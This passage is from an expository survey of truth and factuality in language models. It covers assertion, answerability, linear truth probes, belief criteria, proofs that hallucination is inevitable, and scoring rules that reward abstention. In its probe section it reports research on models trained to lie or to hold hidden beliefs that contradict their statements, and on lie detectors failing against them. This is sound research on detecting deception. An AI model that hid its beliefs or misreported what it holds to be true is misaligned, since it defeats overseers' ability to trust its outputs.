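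In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau argues that language models may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions, so settling the debate about reference would not explain factuality. Poibeau instead uses Brandom's ideas to focus on assertion, commitment and accountability. A person who states that Canberra is the capital of Australia takes on a duty to give reasons if challenged, and to withdraw either that claim or any later claim that conflicts with it. In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) similarly wants a system's outputs to depend on justifications that people can challenge, and not on confidence alone. Both proposals concern how people build and use a system, and developers could follow them without first deciding whether its words refer.

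### Assertion and indifference to truth

A language model might produce meaningful sentences without asserting them, as an actor does. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. One fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

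Arai and Tsugawa, by contrast, count negative feedback during training as a kind of sanction. The disagreement depends on whether adjusting a system is enough to sanction it. A person who loses a reputation for honesty usually has a reason to care, whereas a low score only changes a language model's parameters. Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. If a shop's website uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, it is natural to treat the answers as the shop's and to complain to the shop when they are wrong.

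Others look for a middle position. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious reasons both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions, and classes them as "proto-assertors". In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and answers that it depends on the framework.

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a different charge, that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. They relied on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. On this account, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, since he is not trying to get the facts right. The charge seems to apply only to something with intentions, yet in *Correction*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) are not confident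 that chatbots have any.

Even if language models are bullshitters, it doesn't follow that their output can't be true or false. Frankfurt held that bullshit need not be false, so a bullshitter's statement can be true by luck. Indifference to the truth is a fault in how someone came to make a statement, and it doesn't stop the statement from having a truth value.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) accepts the resemblance to bullshit but argues that a bullshitter understands what truth is and could start caring about it, whereas a language model has no concept of truth to disregard. According to the paper, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while only whole propositions are true or false. Nothing inside the model corresponds to a proposition, so truth cannot constrain what it generates. The paper calls this the truth representation problem and separates it from the truth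 source problem, which is that neither the training text nor the user's messages reliably mark what is true. Solving the source problem would not solve the representation problem, because a model trained only on true sentences could still blend two of them into a false one. The paper proposes representing simple propositions directly in the basic layer of vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes with.

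The paper assumes that outputs can be true or false, since it describes hallucinations as false statements. It also seems too quick to conclude that truth cannot constrain generation. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, what the code does affects what the model writes later, whether or not anything inside the model represents a proposition, which is an empirical question.

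### Inherited and live answerability

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, grants that a language model's words may have content and refer to things, and asks what could correct them when they are wrong. He calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with the facts can affect what people and machines produce, accept or withdraw. Answerability depends on the whole system around a model, including its tools, its records and anyone who reviews its answers.

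His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". In one case it comes from a calibrated test, backed by logs, reference standards and later checks that could expose an error. In the other, a language model with no access to the sample produces it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the test's figure depends on how much lead the sample contains, so the model's figure would be right only by luck.

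The second case may still involve what Reynolds calls derivative answerability, which a model inherits from its training text. Chemists have measured many samples and corrected one another's mistakes, so a model trained on text that reflects this work may give reliable answers about how lead behaves. The model inherits answerability only if the original corrections were meant to get the facts right, which rules out propaganda revised to suit its audience.

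Live answerability requires a current route from the facts to the output. If someone adds lead to the sample today, the test will give a new figure, while the model will go on producing whatever its training made likely. Giving the model access to the test would supply such a route. But a route alone does not guarantee that anyone corrects an error. For that, which he calls corrective control, Reynolds requires five things, illustrated here with the lead test:

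- Changes in the facts reach the arrangement, as when more lead raises the reading.
- The arrangement can detect a mismatch, for instance by testing a reference sample whose lead content is known.
- The check doesn't repeat the original error, as a second instrument calibrated against the same faulty standard would.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response, for instance by pointing to the instrument and not the sample.
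- Someone or something can correct the result in time.

A thermometer with an excellent alarm lacks corrective control if everyone ignores the alarm. Corrective control can also be temporary. When a user corrects a chatbot, it may revise its answer for the rest of the conversation but repeat the error in the next one. Training a model against a program that checks arithmetic provides corrective control during training, but the model can't use that program to check the figures it produces afterwards.

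Reynolds thinks his account explains hallucinations better than indifference does, because a better attitude would not help if the relevant facts cannot affect the output. He proposes testing his account by asking some medical questions that published guidelines answer and others that require a measurement from the patient. Document search should mainly help with the first kind and a measuring tool with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his account. He admits that a simpler theory, based only on what information a system receives, predicts the same pattern. So far he has tried his method of comparing such theories only on simulated data, which can't show that his distinctions predict how real systems behave.

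### Sentences and their readers

Anyone who denies that a chatbot's words have meaning still has to explain how people learn things from it. Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and getting the answer "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, "bat" means nothing here. But readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and they take "bat" to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning". Readers can gain a true belief about bats this way, and even knowledge.

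Their explanation leads to a weaker position, on which readers can assess a sentence as true or false whatever produced it. If ants traced "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in the sand, they would have said nothing, but someone who read the marks as English could still check the sentence and find it true. Tarski's definition of truth similarly applies to sentences under an interpretation and doesn't mention a speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the model's sentence may have a meaning of its own, and Hattangadi and Schoubye think that the reader supplies it, but they could all agree on whether the sentence is true.

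The choice of interpretation matters more under the weaker position. When Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is "quite tall", she means for his age, and a hearer who is unsure can ask her. If a language model has no intentions, nothing about the model determines the right standard of tallness, and two graders could reasonably choose different ones. The user's question usually makes clear which interpretation to use, as it does with the flying mammals.

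A grader can also interpret answers too generously. Hattangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation likely to teach the reader most, which is sensible for someone who wants to learn about bats. A grader who did this would tend to pick interpretations that make answers true, and so would overestimate the model's accuracy. It is safer to use the question to settle the interpretation before checking the answer, as with the Medicaid limits.

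## Whether a language model represents truth internally

Even if readers supply the meaning of a language model's sentences, the model may process true and false statements differently. If researchers could find an internal state that marks statements as true, they might try to use that state to define truth for the model.

This definition can count a false statement as true. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, it may also have internally marked that date as correct. The definition would then make the date true for the model, although Kalai was born in autumn. An internal mark can show at most what a model believes. Finding one would still be useful, because a model may output a statement that it internally marks as false, and people could detect this by reading the mark.

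### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. The model works through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers build a linear probe for truth in four steps:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
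2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token.
3. They look for a direction in which the activations of true statements differ from those of false ones. The simplest choice is the average for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.
4. For a new statement, they measure how far its activations lie in that direction and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1.

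Suppose each statement produced only two numbers, with an average of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is (2, 1), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 0.5), so its score is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns 1.5 into about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

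The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones, but not that the model uses this information.

### Contrast-consistent search

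Early work on probes for truth, from 2022 to 2024, studied models that are now old, but it raised problems that later work still faces. One is that people have to label the training examples as true or false, so they can't train a probe this way on questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by looking for a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

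Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". The activations for the two texts differ partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activations from every $x^+$ and the average "No" activations from every $x^-$. They then adjust a linear probe $p$ to minimize the average of

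$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second term penalizes it. Some values show how the terms work together:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
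| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The top two rows have the same total, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. A probe that got every question wrong would therefore score as well as one that got every question right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy.

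"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe trained without labels on six models and ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the questions, the probe averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Most models were not misled by prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed high, at 83.8 per cent, which suggests that the model's activations still contained the right answers.

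*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method's constraint is not specific to knowledge. Any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest can satisfy it, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe sets $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss even though it reports only whether the number of letters is even. Its answers can be consistent without being true, just as a consistent account of Australia can name Sydney as the capital.

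The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes identified Alice's opinion instead. In a third, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes matched her wrong answers on that subject, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

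Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than the opinion itself. Either way, the probes did not track the review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to salience. Subtracting the averages removes the largest difference between the two texts, but the next largest may not be the one between true and false.

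### Supervised probes and the word "not"

Training with labels avoids the banana problem, because the outputs of a probe that detected the added word would not match the labels. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and got high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested these probes on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the training data included some other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search also failed on negated statements.

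A probe may have learned that "Paris" and "France" go together. If no statements are negated, this association is enough to tell true statements from false ones, but adding "not" to a true statement makes it false without changing the association. The probability of the text is also a poor guide to truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

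Marks and Tegmark trained and tested probes on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with their negations or opposites. Probes for the larger LLaMA-2 models also worked well on subjects they had not been trained on. After training only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, they classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the sets of statements, so the other probes were detecting more than plausibility.

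Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction that a probe finds. They showed a model a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new false statement, and added the direction to the model's activations as it processed the new one. A score of 0 means this changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by subtracting averages scored 0.85. One found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, scored only 0.33, although it classified statements about as accurately. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it finds. The direction from the probe for likely text scored 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

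### Newer evidence

Pretraining rewards a model for matching documents, so it is not obvious why the model would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation using a very small network. In their artificial training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Detecting that a passage had begun with a falsehood therefore helped the network predict what came next. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps but learned to separate true from false only much later. The researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

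The same explanation allows for other features too. Falsehoods also cluster in text by people who share a misconception, so a model could improve its predictions by identifying who is writing. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps predict what those people write.

A probe with only two answers has to call "Sherlock Holmes had type O blood" true or false, although the statement has no truth value even within the stories. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class, "neither", and combines the probe with conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting errors that lets a classifier withhold a verdict. A third class is clearly needed, but it can mix statements that have no truth value, like the one about Holmes, with statements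 whose truth value the model cannot know, like a claim about an unseen coin.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, use the probabilities of text and not the activations. They measure how probable a model finds a claim $y$ after a description of factual statements, $q_1(y)$, and after a description of non-factual ones, $q_0(y)$. The evidence for the claim is

$$E(y) = \log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y).$$

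Rare words and awkward grammar make a claim less probable under both descriptions, so the subtraction removes much of their effect. If the average log-probability per token is −2.0 after the factual description and −2.5 after the other, then $E$ is 0.5, and the sigmoid function converts this to a confidence of about 0.62. The conversion assumes that true and false claims are equally common. When 90 per cent of the claims were false, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from about 0.1 to about 0.4.

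The researchers tested the method on nearly 49,000 statements in eight languages, using twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters, each in two versions. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Four of the languages show the range:

| Language | AUROC | Calibration error |
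|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| German | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Thai | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Thai and Hindi have the smallest calibration errors only because the confidences stay close to 0.5 and half the claims are true. The method hardly separates true claims from false ones in these languages. The statements are translations of one another, so a state that marked propositions as true would mark the Hindi sentence as it marks the English one. Srey and colleagues narrowed this gap without Hindi labels by training a model to give each Hindi claim the same evidence score as its English translation. In one model, this raised the Hindi AUROC from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English.

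Averaged over all eight languages, the contrast method had an AUROC of 0.69, the same as asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports an average AUROC of 0.82 from asking models, including some trained to lie, whether their own statements were truthful. Its best technique, asking a model trained for honesty, reached 0.88.

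The hardest test is a model that says one thing and believes another. Researchers usually create this by telling a model to lie, but in *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney confirmed these beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. When models lied on instruction, four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning still averaged 82 per cent across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

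### The identification problem

Suppose that a probe handles negation, works in every language and is never wrong on the test questions. It may still have found something other than truth. To train and test it, researchers need statements whose truth they know, and on such statements several properties coincide:

| Statement | True | Experts believe it | A labeller would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
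| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | yes | yes | yes |
| "17 is prime" | yes | yes | yes |
| "4,817 × 6,293 = 30,313,381", with a labeller who slips up | yes | yes | no |
| "Stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers", in 1970 | no | yes | yes |

Only the first two rows resemble the statements in a normal test set, and they don't show which column a probe has learned. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels record what people know about the world, and that nobody has a well-defined way to label what the model knows.

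Researchers could use long sums to test whether a probe detects truth or only predicts what a labeller would say. They could train the probe on labels from people working in a hurry, then test it on sums that those people tend to get wrong and a calculator can check. If the probe's outputs matched the calculator's results, it would not simply be predicting the labeller's answers.

Separating truth from expert belief is harder, because researchers normally learn the truth from experts. They could address this by training a new language model on text about an invented world. They would simulate, say, a few hundred diseases and their causes, and generate three kinds of document from the simulation: patients' test results, textbooks by experts who are wrong about some of the diseases, and quizzes marked by people who are wrong about others. They would train the probe only on diseases where the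 textbooks and the markers are both right, then apply it to the rest. Where the textbooks contradicted the test results, the probe's output would match the textbooks if it had found expert belief, and the test results if it had found something closer to truth. The researchers could then shift the model's activations in the probe's direction and see whether the model predicted different results for new patients.

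Even a clear result might not apply to commercial models, which may work differently from a small model trained on invented diseases. Where the simulated test results were misleading, no probe could recover the true cause, because nothing in the text would indicate it. At best, a probe would detect an internal state that follows the evidence, which is closer to a reasonable claim than to a true one.

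### Four criteria for belief

Some critics argue that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth in some areas because this helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track truth because this helps it predict text.

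They also explain why the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work. An economist can offer someone a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and see which bet the person takes. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it may not want one. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation that meets four criteria, each to a greater or lesser degree:

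- Accuracy: it should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic and probability, cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not.
- Uniformity: one way of reading it should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
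- Use: the model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be fairer to a model that had learned from misleading text. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones. But they accept that reasonableness may be the better criterion for models trained on specially chosen text.

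No single criterion is enough to show that a language model represents truth internally. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy, and their probes failed on statements containing "not". Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence, which any feature can satisfy. Marks and Tegmark found evidence of accuracy, some uniformity and use, but only for simple statements. The results in Hindi and Thai count against uniformity.

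Even all four tests together would not fully solve the identification problem, because a representation that passes them could track how probable experts consider each claim rather than whether it is true. Such a representation could be accurate, apply to every subject and guide the model's output. It could also be coherent, for example by giving 0.5 to both "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and its negation. A representation of which claims experts accept would fail the coherence test, because experts accept neither of these.

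Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Smolin (2026) is more optimistic. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers a single hidden degree of belief from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions generally worked better for more capable models, and Smolin finds it useful to describe highly capable ones as holding beliefs. These results are evidence that something guides the model's outputs consistently, as a belief would, but they do not locate a state inside the model or show that the belief is true.

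### Whether language models know things

Knowledge requires more than belief, and specialists disagree about whether language models have knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people in *Defining Knowledge*. About half described themselves as philosophers, 36 per cent as computer scientists, and the rest as both or neither.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
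|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

About half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, while about half of the philosophers disagreed. Both groups most favoured a definition on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the knower reaches the truth because they aim at it. The percentages are rough because there were fewer than 40 computer scientists, and the models that respondents had in mind are now old.

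Fierro and colleagues use an example from Llama-3-8B to show that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. Under a strict definition, which requires a true belief to fit with everything else the model believes, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under a definition that requires a justification, it does, because it could explain step by step which features make a platypus a mammal. Both verdicts rely on the model's answers, so neither needs a probe.

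*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tests a related ability in 24 models, that of distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. The benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In one task, a user says something like "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks, "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, although the belief is false.

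GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2 per cent of questions about the user's beliefs when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The newer models in the study averaged 95 per cent on false beliefs attributed to a third person, compared with 62.6 per cent on the user's own false beliefs.

The difference suggests that these models could represent a false belief as a belief, since they usually did so when someone other than the user held it. Post-training may partly explain this, because it rewards models for correcting users' mistakes. A model that replies "No, the capital is Canberra" has answered a question about Australia instead of one about what the user believes. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most of the models did not reliably apply the rule that only true things can be known. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are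 well behind current models, so the figures may no longer hold.

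## Proofs that language models must sometimes err

Some researchers have tried to prove that no language model can avoid all errors. Each proof needs a definition of a correct answer, and that definition largely determines what the proof implies for real systems.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines correctness by a ground-truth function $f$, which gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. The function must be computable, meaning that some program can calculate it. Under the paper's definition, a language model hallucinates if it disagrees with $f$ on at least one input at every stage of its training.

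Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here it is with three language models and three questions:

| | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Is 17 prime? | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | no |
| Model C | yes | no | **no** |
| $f$ | no | no | yes |

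Reversing the answers in bold gives $f$. Model A's answer then differs from $f$ on the first question, B's on the second and C's on the third, so all three models hallucinate. In the full proof the table is infinite, with a row for each language model at each stage of its training and a column for every possible input. A program can list the models and inputs and run each model on them, so $f$ is computable. The proof of a second theorem gives each model infinitely many errors by defining $f$ so that its output for input number $i$ differs from those of all the first $i$ models. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later one.

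Xu and colleagues' list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which covers existing language models. The function $f$ is designed so that every model on the list errs. In the table above, every answer that is really correct counts as an error under $f$, and every real mistake counts as correct. The theorem shows that some such function exists for each list, but not that the facts about capitals or prime numbers form one. A program that stores all the capitals, for example, makes no mistakes about them. Even for $f$, a program outside the list gets every value right, since $f$ is computable.

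The theorem shows that no training procedure can learn every computable function from examples. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion follows only if people ask real models about a function on which those models fail.

Language models might have to err on some mathematical problems. There are $2^{40}$ strings of 40 letters that use only "a" and "b", more than a trillion, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so no language model with the kind of running-time limit described can list them all for every length. Xu and colleagues also mention satisfiability, which such models cannot always decide correctly if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe.

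The theorem covers language models that learn about $f$ only from examples of inputs and outputs, so Xu and colleagues say it does not apply to a model that gets further information from a database or a search tool. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error because it differs from $f$'s output.

### Extensions of the diagonal argument

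Many questions have several acceptable answers, so *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) lets $f$ accept a set of answers. It constructs $f$ to accept every answer except the listed model's most probable one. If a question has 1,000 possible answers, the proof guarantees only that the model gives the excluded answer a probability of at least 1/1,000.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds a proof based on the halting problem. The problem is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that a language model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could then solve the halting problem by storing the right answers for those programs in a table and using the model for the rest. Since that is impossible, the model must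 be wrong about infinitely many programs. The halting problem was not designed to defeat a particular model, and its correct answers are ordinary mathematical facts, unlike $f$ in the diagonal argument. But a model that is allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid the errors.

A model can also make infinitely many errors but only extremely rarely give a user a wrong answer, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out. Suppose that users ask question number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and that a model is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards. The chance that a user gets a wrong answer is then $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The paper proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. Real models also accept inputs only up to a maximum length, so they have finitely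 many possible inputs, and a large enough table could in principle store a correct answer to each.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to the assumptions that every question has one correct answer and that "I don't know" is an error. It argues instead that hallucination is inevitable because language models operate in an open world, where they lack some of the relevant information.

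*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) defines hallucination as confidence beyond what a model's internal components support, a definition that doesn't mention truth. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Two components each give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, and the model combines them by adding their scores on a logarithmic scale. The result for "Canberra" is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 0.94. If both components rely on the same documents, nothing justifies the increase. Karpowicz proves that, under stated conditions, no way of combining components can meet four requirements at once, including truthful reporting and adding no unsupported confidence. The theorem doesn't show that the model's answer is false, and in this example the answer is true.

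### Why facts seen once lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues use probability instead of computability. They divide the plausible statements a language model might produce into a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume the training text contains only valid statements, and they define the error rate, err, as the total probability that the model assigns to statements in $E$.

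Their theorem relates producing statements to judging them. Suppose that someone mixes statements from the training text with an equal number of errors picked at random, and uses the language model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set. If this sorts a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the mixture wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

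$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual frequency in the training text. It is small for a calibrated model. The proof considers two kinds of sorting mistake:

- Errors above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so if they make up 10 per cent of $E$, the model gives them more than 10 per cent of its total probability.
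- Valid statements below the threshold. If they make up 10 per cent of the training text, the model must give everything below the threshold at least 10 per cent, less $\delta$. The valid statements there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, so the rest goes to errors.

Adding the two amounts gives the inequality. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the mixture. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the sorting is wrong 10 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, the error rate is at least $0.2 - 0.005 - 0.01 = 0.185$.

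Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier proved a special case about facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a calibrated language model should hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses this share mainly to estimate how many facts are missing from the text, a method due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in a text appear only once, the next such statement has about a 20 per cent chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the text. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to unseen birthdays, and nearly all of it goes to wrong dates because the text doesn't indicate which ones are right.

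The argument depends on a language model's calibration, but not on how the model works inside. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be terrible at predicting text. Post-training can move a model toward giving that answer. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

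### Scoring rules that reward abstention

Most tests use the same right-or-wrong scoring that rewards lucky guesses in training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

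They propose telling the model how the test scores errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. The same answer can be worth giving under one threshold and not under another:

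| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

This is the same calculation as the roofer's, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of $t/(1-t)$. It makes a reasonable answer the best policy for the model, but someone must still choose $t$ to suit the stakes.

Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared ordinary answers with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the precaution improved every model's score at all four thresholds. (At a threshold of 0, where abstaining never helps,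 the model instead chose the better of its two answers.) Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that a more careful method scores better under stated penalties, but the researchers did not train a model with those penalties.

Developers can also use such rules in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model state its confidence $p$ with each answer, and averages the reward over many thresholds. One version gives

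$$R = v - (p - v)^2,$$

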